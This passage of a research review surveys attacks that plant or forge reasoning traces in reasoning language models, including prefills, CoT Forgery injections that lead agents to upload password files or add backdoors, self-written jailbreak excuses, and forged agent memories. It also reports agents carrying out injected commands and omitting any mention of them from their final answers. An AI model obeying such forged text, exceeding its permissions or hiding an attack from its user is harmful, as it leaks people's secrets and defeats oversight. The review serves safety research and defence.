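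The data from Li and colleagues show how much depends on this choice, because they judged the trace and the final answer separately. For three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.5-Air, they give SorryBench results both with and without planted text. Averaging the four models and working out the overlap gives these shares of responses:

| Trace | Final answer | No planted text | Planted trace | Judging the answer only | Judging both parts |
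|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 83.7% | 62.6% | Safe | Safe |
| Harmful | Safe | 5.5% | 20.4% | Safe | Harmful |
| Safe | Harmful | 5.4% | 6.8% | Harmful | Harmful |
| Harmful | Harmful | 5.4% | 10.2% | Harmful | Harmful |

The planted trace raised the rate of harmful responses from 10.8% to 17.0%, or about 6 percentage points, when only the final answer was scored. Counting the reasoning trace as well, the rate rose from 16.3% to 37.4%, or about 21 points. The attack looks more than three times as effective by the second method, even though the models and responses are the same. About two thirds of the harmful traces under attack ended in a safe answer.

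Whether harmful text in the reasoning is counted also affects how dangerous reasoning itself appears. Without planted text, the same four models gave harmful responses 9.3% of the time when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the rate was 16.3% counting both the reasoning and the final answer, but 10.8% counting only the answer. Most of the apparent increase therefore came from harmful text in the reasoning that the models did not repeat in their answers.

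Judges can mistake a discussion of harm for harmful content, which would inflate the figures for unsafe traces. A model may need to describe what a request involves before it can explain why it should refuse, and Li and colleagues report that their judge, Qwen3Guard, sometimes flagged traces that did this. In one example, it labeled the same harmless refusal "unsafe" about 10% of the time. Li and colleagues took the majority of nine judgments for each response, which would almost always correct an error that rare, but not one that the judge made consistently on a certain kind of trace.

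Struppek and colleagues guarded against this by requiring both a high usefulness score from one judge and a "harmful" label from a second. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 32.4% under this requirement, but would have been 87.7% or 97.2% using either judge alone.

The right scoring method depends on who can read the trace. Someone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes, including any harmful instructions that come before a final refusal. For that attacker, researchers should count harmful traces, provided the judge looks for usable content. All six models in the test by Peng and colleagues have open weights, so their safety scores may understate what such an attacker could obtain.

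When a provider hides a hosted model's reasoning, the final answer is the better measure of what the user receives. This holds only while the trace stays hidden, and the replay attacks described earlier could expose it until providers blocked them. If a product shows users a summary of the trace, researchers would need to judge the summary too.

Tests of whether a model can recover from bad reasoning should also judge the final answer. Peng and colleagues wanted to train models to recover in this way, and a response that begins with a harmful plan, then flags the problem and refuses, meets that goal. The plan in the trace can still give an attacker what they wanted, so studies should report harmful traces and harmful answers separately.

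## Why does a model follow reasoning that it did not write?

A language model's next token depends on the text so far, whoever wrote it. This explains how a planted trace can affect the answer, but not why it so often outweighs the model's training to refuse. Researchers have three main explanations: refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an output, models get little practice at recovering from bad reasoning, and the internal signal for refusal weakens while the model reasons. The second explanation fits the results on planted traces best, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. A model may also mistake planted text for its own, which matters most for forged reasoning in prompts and documents.

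### Whether the trace causes the answer

A model might decide whether to refuse as soon as it has read the request, in which case changing its reasoning trace would have little effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested this on four open-weight models with 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five traces per request, then five final answers from each trace. A judge gave each answer a StrongREJECT score, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

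If the trace made no difference, answers written after the same trace should vary about as much as answers written after different ones. They varied less. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests:

| Model | Mean score | All answers to a request | Answers after one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
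| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall occurs because the groups are smaller. Suppose that one answer out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0. The standard deviation of all 25 is 0.196. If the answers are grouped by trace, five to each, the standard deviation is 0.4 for one trace and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. The standard deviation would therefore fall by 59% even if the traces had no influence, and only gpt-oss-20b shows a larger fall.

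Results for individual requests are more convincing. For one harmful request, the researchers drew ten answers from each of five traces by DeepSeek Llama-8B. All 30 answers from three of the traces scored 0, and all 20 from the other two scored 1. The request was the same each time, so the text of the traces must have made the difference. But the researchers picked this request because the trace seemed decisive, and many other requests led to a refusal whatever the trace. Their examples for gpt-oss-20b are borderline, such as a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned.

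Yamaguchi and colleagues then tested when the outcome becomes fixed. For each of two models, they took 32 requests of this kind, cut the traces after each sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. The first sentence often settled the outcome for DeepSeek Llama-8B, while for gpt-oss-20b the outcome developed gradually over the whole trace.

They also planted single opening sentences in DeepSeek Llama-8B's trace and sampled 15 continuations of each. Two openings with almost the same meaning produced average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Openings that described a user's request mostly led to refusals, while openings that started the task directly often led to compliance. The results were similar in DeepSeek Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same teacher model.

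### Planted errors in mathematics

Models also follow planted reasoning on tasks that don't involve refusal. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics problems and changed one or more digits in the results without changing the steps. They then gave the question and the altered reasoning to five models. The prompt presented the reasoning as the model's own earlier thinking, so this was forged reasoning rather than a prefill. Each model had already solved the problem correctly without this reasoning.

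Their measure of how far a model gave in is

r = T / (2T − C)

where T is the number of altered digits and C is the number of them that the model's answer reproduced. A model that reproduces none scores 0.5, and one that reproduces them all scores 1. On six word problems with one altered digit each, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini 0.50.

In a multiplication problem, R1 redid the calculation and got the right two numbers for the final addition, but it wrote down the planted total, which was off by exactly one million.

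Warnings had a limited effect. Adding a warning to the prompt that the earlier thinking was wrong and should be ignored lowered R1's average only to 0.83 and left Kimi and Doubao at 1.00. Prefilling R1's answer with a statement that the earlier result was wrong lowered its average to 0.50, but on long multiplications, the same prefill made R1 do worse than it did with no warning.

Models resisted more when more digits were wrong, which suggests that they do some checking but miss small errors. Changing the final digits also had more effect than deleting or inserting whole steps. This may be why the flawed mathematical traces in Peng and colleagues' test did much less damage. Those traces stopped after 200 words, often before any result, so the model still had most of the work to do.

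Six word problems are too few to rank the models, but the experiment shows that models can adopt a planted conclusion even when they are able to work out the right one. An explanation based only on refusal training is therefore incomplete.

Edits made by hand can produce text that the model would almost never write, so the model may be reacting partly to the oddness of the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences that a model had written itself and regenerating what came after them.

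### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The oldest of the three explanations comes from work on models that write no reasoning trace. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) argues that safety training can take a shortcut, changing a model's probabilities mainly over its first few output tokens. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment, and its 2024 version already used the idea to explain why prefill attacks work.

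*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training would have this effect. People usually refuse at the start of a reply, so the examples that models learn from also put the refusal there. Early tokens strongly influence everything after them, so changing them is efficient. Training methods also penalize the model for moving far from its original behavior, to keep it useful.

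The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the original model's π₀. For a whole output, it is a sum with one term per token:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL( π( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The average E is over outputs that the trained model writes. Once an output opens with a refusal, the original model would probably continue it as a refusal too, so the later terms can stay close to zero. Training the model to refuse therefore adds least to the sum if it changes the first few tokens and little else. Outputs that open by agreeing to a harmful request also become so rare that training hardly affects how the model continues from such an opening, which is what a prefill makes it do.

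An early comparison supports this account. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) tested two 13-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna with safety training and Wizard-Vicuna without it. Safety training gave no protection against prefilled answers to AdvBench requests. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and both are old.

Later work tried to extend the protection further into the output. Qi and colleagues report that deeper safety training made models more robust to prefills and two other kinds of attack. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, had models reassess the request and their own earlier tokens while writing, and also found them more resistant to attack. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* treats the weakness at the start of an output as a special case,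 because short insertions at any point can change how safe the rest is.

In Peng and colleagues' test, planted reasoning traces made four DeepSeek models much less safe. The simple version of the explanation does not predict this result. A model given a planted trace still writes the opening words of its final answer, so a refusal that depends on those words should survive.

The shallow-training explanation could still hold if it applied to the opening of the trace. This fits DeepSeek Llama-8B, where the first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome. It also fits DeepSeek-R1, which was easier to attack through the start of its trace than through the start of its answer. It does not fit the gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b, so shallow training probably describes some reasoning models much better than others.

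### Too little practice with bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues point to a lack of practice, which arises because the model answers from traces it wrote itself during reinforcement learning. As the model gets safer, it writes fewer bad traces and so has fewer chances to learn what to do after one.

A short calculation shows how quickly these chances run out. Let q be the share of harmful requests for which the model writes an approving trace, and h the share of those traces that lead to a harmful answer. If cautious traces never lead to harm, then

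P(harmful answer) = q × h

The invented model in the first section had q = 2% and h = 80%, so it gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time. If it learned to recover more often and h fell to 70%, that rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points. If q were 0.1%, the same improvement would lower the rate by only 0.01 points. The reward for learning to recover therefore shrinks along with q, even though h determines the rate of harmful answers once an attacker plants the trace.

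This explanation resembles shallow safety training, since in both cases the model learns little about text that it rarely writes. But it applies wherever that text appears in the output, so it covers bad reasoning inserted halfway through, as well as a planted trace after which the model writes the opening of the answer itself. It also applies to mathematics, where a model seldom has to correct a wrong digit in an otherwise careful calculation.

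The closest evidence from training histories comes from comparing DeepSeek Llama-8B with gpt-oss-20b. The DeepSeek model learned by imitating R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, including a stage in which it reasoned about safety rules and a judge model scored the result. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. They can't confirm this from two models, which also differ in size. The DeepSeek model also has no documented safety training, so the contrast may reflect how much safety training each model had rather than the training method.

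Reinforcement learning may also make the answer depend more on the trace. Once gpt-oss-20b had written a trace, its answers hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This is useful when the trace is sound, but a model that follows its own trace so closely could also follow a planted one. These measurements don't test that, because gpt-oss-20b wrote all the traces itself.

A direct test would be to train models on flawed traces and check whether the models recover more often. Peng and colleagues compare flawed prefills with sound ones in their work on RECAP, a training method.

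### A refusal signal that fades or drops

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. At each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction, v. Scaled to length 1, it yields a measure of how strong the refusal signal is at a token with activations a:

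R = ⟨a, v⟩

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested such a direction in Qwen3-14B. Removing it from the activations raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut the model's compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed refusal directions from four other reasoning models and found the effect less reliable than in ordinary chat models. Removing them also typically reduced the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. R is therefore a useful but probably incomplete measure of refusal.

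#### Fading over a long trace

Zhao and colleagues studied an attack that makes a model work through a long, harmless puzzle before it responds to a harmful request. The model generates this reasoning itself. On 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against four commercial models from 2025.

To see what the puzzle does, the researchers cut Qwen3-14B's reasoning at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, R fell for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but changed little for harmless ones. They call this drop refusal dilution.

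They then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the heads gave less weight to the harmful part of the prompt relative to the puzzle. Disabling six of the 60 heads where this was clearest lowered R more than disabling six heads chosen at random.

That result shows that the selected heads support the refusal signal, but not that long reasoning weakens refusal by acting on them. The experiment also measured R, not the model's answers. Evidence from answers is mixed. In a pilot test, s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was cut to almost nothing, 51% at its natural length and 80% when the prompt asked for more reasoning. GPT-5-mini showed no such trend under the attack, which succeeded 72%, 76% and 68% of the time at minimal, low and high reasoning effort.

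If a short planted trace weakens the refusal signal, it must do so mainly through its content, because its length can't explain the effect. A 200-word trace is roughly 270 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the shortest trace that Zhao and colleagues measured.

#### Dropping at the end of the trace

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a sudden drop in refusal instead of a gradual one. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, and applied the classifier at every token. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the trace, stayed high, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, around the tag that closes the trace. Qwen3-Thinking and other models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

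A small number of attention heads worked against refusal at that point. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. Two of the DeepSeek models had started at 19% to 38%, depending on the set of requests. By contrast, the heads found in Qwen3-14B supported refusal. Both results can be correct, because the two studies used different models and very different traces.

The classifier's training examples of refusal were all responses to harmful requests, while its other examples came from ordinary conversations. It may therefore have learned to identify harmful topics rather than upcoming refusals. If so, a high score in the middle of a trace means that the model has detected the harm, but not necessarily that it was about to refuse.

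Yin and colleagues also cut traces short and made the models answer at once, which produced a smaller drop and more refusals. Closing the trace right after a tailored prefill had the reverse effect on Qwen3-Next Thinking, as the previous section described, probably because of what each model would have written next. Weakly trained models tend to reason their way toward compliance, so stopping them helps, whereas Qwen3-Next Thinking often reasons its way back to a refusal if it can continue.

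Both studies measured the refusal signal in traces that the models wrote themselves. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* examined inserted text and reports that how closely a model's activations match refusal directions doesn't predict how well the model resists the insertion. A weakening refusal signal may therefore accompany a harmful answer without explaining why some models follow inserted text and others don't.

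### Excuses that models write themselves

Models can also write the kind of reasoning that an attacker would plant without an attacker's involvement. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine models that had received extra reasoning training, mostly on mathematics, science or code. When asked for something harmful, these models often wrote an excuse into the trace and then helped. Although nothing in the requests suggested it, some assumed that the user was a security professional or a student, and others treated the request as fiction or speculated that the act might be legal in another country.

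The models had attack success rates below 5% on StrongREJECT before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. These rates are somewhat inflated, because a response counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. The traces also had a 500-token limit, which left the models little room to recover late in the trace. Excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so they explain only part of the loss of safety.

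The models made these excuses even though they could usually recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the trace had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether the requests were safe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. The excuses also did not come straight from the training examples. One model family, s1.1, had trained on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in them.

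To test what an excuse does, Yong and Bach stopped the 7B model of that family whenever it wrote one and regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse. The earlier text was the same in both versions. They measured the change along two directions in the activations, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request appears to the model:

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
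|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated without an excuse | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The model wrote both sentences itself, so this comparison avoids the problem with manual edits. In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the activations back toward perceived harm after an excuse, and the model refused more often the harder they pushed.

The same excuses also work on models that did not write them. Adding them to harmful requests bypassed refusals in the original Qwen model and in models from other families. An attacker who plants such an excuse is therefore using reasoning that already leads the model to comply when the model generates it on its own.

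Researchers disagree about how reasoning training affects a model's earlier safety training. Yong and Bach argue that the models have not simply forgotten how to refuse, since they still recognize harm. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Thinking Backfires* that after training on certain reasoning patterns, reasoning and safety became more entangled in the neurons most important for safety. The more entangled they were, the more of its safety training the model forgot. Both could be true if a model partly loses the habit of refusing but still knows what is harmful.

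A small amount of safety training undid most of the damage. Yong and Bach added 50 randomly chosen examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples and trained the 7B model again. It then refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Yin and colleagues got a similar result with two DeepSeek models. They trained them on 700 examples, selected from 40,000 because the refusal signal dropped most sharply on them, and attack success rates fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. They did not compare this with 700 randomly chosen examples, so the selection may have mattered less than including some safety examples with reasoning.

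These results suggest a lack of practice rather than a lack of knowledge, because 50 examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful. They don't show that the retrained models would resist a planted trace. But in about 37% of the safe responses from Yong and Bach's retrained model, the model refused even though its trace still contained an excuse.

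## Can forged reasoning work from a prompt, a document or a memory?

Forged reasoning can work from all three, although its success depends heavily on the target model and on how closely the text imitates that model's own reasoning. The attacker can type the forgery into a chat message, hide it in a web page, or write it into the notes that an agent keeps about earlier tasks. (An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line.)

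Unlike a prefill, forged reasoning appears under user or tool tags, where the model should treat it as someone else's text. The model then writes a complete trace of its own, so the forgery usually has to work by making that trace more likely to approve the request. A model that trusted the forgery no more than any other claim by a stranger could reason as cautiously as usual and refuse. Li and colleagues measured a small effect from generic imitations in the prompt, which suggests that most models do roughly this, but other attacks copied the style of the specific model they targeted.

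An early attack of this kind was H-CoT, which Kuo and colleagues presented in February 2025. According to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey later updated to include newer attacks, H-CoT disguises a dangerous request as educational material and adds an altered version of the model's reasoning to the prompt. Refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2% in tests on models including OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Because the attack changed both the request and the reasoning, it's unclear from these tests how much the forged reasoning contributed to the drop.

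### CoT Forgery in chat and in agents

Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery to measure that contribution. The attack leaves the harmful request in plain view and adds a forged passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and ends with the conclusion that an invented policy permits the request. The researchers tried each request once and did not revise forgeries that failed.

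The first test of the forged reasoning was in ordinary chat, with the StrongREJECT requests and six OpenAI models. Without the forgery, the models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 4% of the requests. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini gave harmful answers to more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models to between 17% and 52%. The average across all six was about 60%. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about its safety policies before answering, and had given the GPT-5 models further safeguards, which may explain the GPT-5 models' lower rates.

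Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the forgeries and judged the answers. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer supplied what the request asked for, so a harmless answer to a related question did not count. The same attack also succeeded on 92% of requests with GLM-4.6, 84% with Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% with MiniMax-M2, three models from other companies.

In the second test, an agent had to summarize a web page. It could run commands on a computer that held a file of passwords and keys, and the user's instructions warned it not to carry out malicious commands from the page. The researchers made two versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One contained a hidden command to upload the file. The other contained the same kind of command, followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it.

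A run counted as a success if the agent tried to upload the file, whether or not the upload worked. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of runs, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% for every model. In one published run, the agent first noted in its trace that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then did so, relying on the forged paragraph.

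Unlike the chat test, the agent test had no version in which the same justification appeared in ordinary prose, so some of the increase could come from giving the agent any reason at all.

### Style matters more than the argument

Ye and colleagues rewrote the forgeries so that the invented policy depended on something irrelevant, such as the color of the user's shirt or whether the user owned a lucky coin. These versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, which suggests that models don't judge the forged argument on its merits.

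They then had a language model rewrite each forgery in a normal prose style, with the same invented policy and conclusion. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and it fell sharply for all six models. This also helps explain the small effect that Li and colleagues found, since their passages did not copy the target model's style either.

The researchers removed features of the style one at a time to find out which ones mattered. "CoTness" in the table is their measure of how strongly the model's activations mark a piece of text as the model's own reasoning.

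| Change to the forgery | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural removed | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped fragments turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All style removed | 20% | 10% |

Sentence structure had the largest effect of any single feature. Ye and colleagues give these figures for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate in the main test was above 80%, and 61% is the average for all six models. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

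The test with shirts and coins does not prove that the models ignored the content completely, because the absurd policies still included a statement that the request was allowed. The models may need that statement without checking the reason given for it. But the rewritten versions contained the same statement and mostly failed, so a claim of permission was not enough without the right style.

### How a role probe works

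Ye and colleagues attribute these results to what they call role confusion. They argue that a model infers who wrote a passage mainly from how it sounds, and that it trusts text that sounds like its own reasoning as it would normally trust that reasoning. To test this, they needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to each token.

The obvious method is to collect real conversations and train a classifier to recognize each role from the model's activations. The trouble is that in real conversations, the tags and the style always go together. Reasoning sits between reasoning tags and also sounds like reasoning, so the classifier could learn either one. The researchers avoided this by using the same text for every role:

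1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it from conversations with a model.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside a different set of role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran all 1,250 sequences through the model and recorded its activations at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to predict the tags from the activations.

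The probe gives each role r a weight vector w and a constant b. For a token with activations h, the probability of that role is

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ), summed over all roles s

CoTness is this probability for the reasoning role, and Userness is this probability for the user role. Since the five copies contain identical words, the probe can distinguish the roles only by the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers also added random filler in places so that the probe could not use a token's position to identify its role.

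They then applied the probe to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gave advice about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning tokens averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's 5%. The probe had not been trained on conversations, so this tested whether it worked on real dialogue.

Next, they removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only about tags should have had no signal left to detect, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the entire conversation inside user tags, as if a user had pasted it into a message. The reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. In this conversation, reasoning style had the same effect on the activations as reasoning tags, and it outweighed the actual tags when the two conflicted.

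The tomato example is only one conversation. In a larger test of 200 conversations and four open-weight models, text written by users kept a Userness of 76% to 88% when the researchers put it inside tool tags. That test covered the user and assistant roles. The evidence about the reasoning role comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b, including its readings on the StrongREJECT attacks. In those attacks, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for versions of the forged reasoning in normal prose.

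The readings also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 chat attacks, half of them in normal prose, by the CoTness of the forged text. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest readings and 90% in the group with the highest.

A similar pattern appeared in attacks without forged reasoning. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 frames, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest Userness to 70% where it had the highest. The relationship held after they accounted for the role each frame claimed. In their regression, each 10-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

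### Whether role confusion is the cause

Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as a causal driver of these attacks. Their strongest evidence is that when they deliberately changed the style, both CoTness and attack success fell. This shows that style affects both, but not that it affects attack success *through* CoTness. Plain prose might lower the CoTness reading and separately make it easier for the model to recognize the invented policy as a trick.

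A more direct test changes the internal signal without changing the text. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, which writes no separate reasoning trace. It studies a simpler distinction than Ye and colleagues did, between an instruction the model should carry out and the same words given as data, such as in a note to summarize. A classifier could tell the two apart from the model's activations with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did so even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks that had held in training.

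They then took pairs of user requests that called for different tools, such as a weather service and a calculator. Let h be the activations for one request, h′ those for the other, and d the direction, scaled to length 1, that separates instructions from data. They replaced only the part of h that lies along d:

h_new = h + d ⟨d, h′ − h⟩

At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although the classifier could already identify the role at those layers. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Replacing everything except the part along d changed the choice in only 4% to 7% of cases.

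A probe can therefore read a signal accurately at a layer where changing that signal has no effect on the model's behavior. This matters for the CoT Forgery results because Ye and colleagues took their main readings from middle layers. The later layers are more favorable to their account, but the direction that separates instructions from data must also carry information about which tool to use, because both requests in each pair came from the user and differed in the tool they needed. In a separate set of controlled attacks, reducing the signal along this direction at layer 24 lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26% without making the model worse at harmless tasks.

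The answer also seems to differ between models. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) confirmed that Userness predicts successful injections on gpt-oss-20b. Changing the activations along the role direction also changed how often attacks succeeded on that model, but not on Qwen3-30B. Ye and colleagues had found strong role confusion in a version of Qwen3-30B too, with user text keeping 76% Userness inside tool tags. Apparently, that model misreads roles much as gpt-oss-20b does, but whether it follows an injection depends on something else.

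Russinovich had more success with a direction based on behavior. For each of five models, he compared activations when the model followed a hidden instruction with activations when it resisted, and subtracted the difference from the activations of all text returned by tools. On held-out test cases, attack success rates fell from 21–100% to 0–17%. The method worked less well when an attacker only wanted to change a detail of an action the agent was already going to take. Nothing in the activations for the retrieved text predicted whether those attacks would succeed. The model's decision could be read from its activations only when it wrote out the detail.

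Role confusion thus predicts successful attacks well and is probably part of their cause in gpt-oss-20b. Nobody has yet done the matching experiment for forged reasoning, which would involve lowering a forgery's CoTness inside the model without changing its wording, then counting refusals.

### A model's own voice and another model's voice

If models recognize their own reasoning by its style, a forgery in the target's style should work better than one in another model's style, and both should work better than an ordinary command. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) compared all three.

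The agent's task was to summarize a business document containing a hidden injection. One injection was an instruction to open a connection through which an outsider could read secret files. Another was an instruction to add a backdoor to a shared software project and upload the result. The targets were two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2.

The ordinary version presented the task as instructions for a security exercise. For the self-voice version, the researchers asked the target model directly to do the task and used the reasoning trace it produced. The cross-voice version used the other model's trace for the same task. They tested each version with and without thinking tags (the markers that open and close a reasoning trace) around the text in the document. They ran each condition 50 times, and a reviewer read every transcript. An attack counted as successful only if the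 agent completed the whole task.

| Target and task | Own voice, tags | Own voice, no tags | Other voice, tags | Other voice, no tags | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, connection | 42% | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, connection | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary injections failed in all 400 runs. Tagged injections in the target's own voice succeeded more often than those in the other model's voice in three of the four rows, by margins too large to attribute to chance. In the fourth row, almost nothing worked. Role confusion predicts this order.

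Illendula and colleagues point out a weakness in their comparison. A self-voice injection contains the target model's plan for the task as well as its style, and a model may more readily continue a plan it would have made anyway. The ordinary version also differs in more than voice, since it gives instructions for an exercise while the others read like someone already at work. Ye and colleagues' rewriting test is cleaner evidence about style because it kept the argument the same.

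The effect of the tags fits the account less well. In the tomato conversation, style alone was enough to produce a high CoTness reading, and removing the tags hardly mattered. Here, text in the model's own voice but without tags succeeded in at most 10% of runs, and adding tags multiplied the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 by about five. Style alone may change how a model represents a passage but not be enough to make an agent carry out an attack.

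The tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, may turn a typed marker into a real role tag, in which case the attacker has written into the reasoning channel itself and the result is closer to a prefill. It may instead break the marker up into ordinary characters, which only imitate a role tag, like the frames that falsely attributed a command to the user.

An earlier experiment in the same paper gives some support to the second reading. The researchers put short, generic forgeries into user messages to try to make three models reveal customer records they had been instructed to protect. Thinking tags raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.4% with GLM-5.3-Flash, although the GLM-5 series no longer uses that tag format. The rate rose from 9.8% to 13.5% with Qwen3.8-27B, and the tags made no clear difference with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Removing thinking tags from incoming text would therefore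 block some attacks on some models, but many would still succeed.

About a fifth of the leaks in that experiment appeared only in the reasoning trace. A filter that checked only final answers would have missed them.

The agents also rarely told the user about injections written as reasoning. When the injection had tags and used the target's own voice, the final answer did not mention it in 68% to 100% of runs, including runs where the attack failed. For ordinary injections, the figure was 0% to 18%. A user who reads only the final answer would therefore usually learn of an ordinary attempt but not a forged one. When GLM-5.2 read MiniMax's reasoning, tags made these omissions much more common, with rates of 92% with tags and 22% without on the connection task. When MiniMax-M2.5 read GLM's reasoning, omissions were slightly more common without tags.

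### Forged entries in an agent's memory

Many agents store notes between tasks, including records of what they decided and why. Before a new task, the software finds the most relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FARMA that forges records of past decisions and the reasons for them.

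A forged memory entry falsely records that a safety check has already taken place. It contains no command or harmful request. For example, an agent that imports patient data should validate the data first, but it may skip this step if its memory shows that another system has validated the source. The attacker then adds more entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent, which makes the false history look well established and the search more likely to return it.

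FARMA differs from CoT Forgery in two ways. First, the user's request is legitimate, so it doesn't trigger the model's refusal training. Second, a FARMA entry is falsely labeled as written by the agent, whereas the role tags around a forgery in a chat message correctly mark it as the user's text.

The attacker needs some way to write to the memory, such as a compromised plugin or a store that several users share. Karamchandani and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SpAIware, in which text from outside the conversation made ChatGPT save the attacker's entries to its long-term memory.

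The experiments covered three simulated agents, with 50 trials each. A trial counted as a success only if the agent acted safely with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged one. The medical agent skipped validation in every trial, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, a question-answering agent skipped its check in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. Those two agents could see other evidence when they made their decision, such as retrieved passages or product listings, while the medical agent had only its memory. The attack only requires the agent to rely on its own records. It does not depend on confusion with a separate reasoning channel, since none of the three models is a reasoning model.

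#### A filter that reads the text

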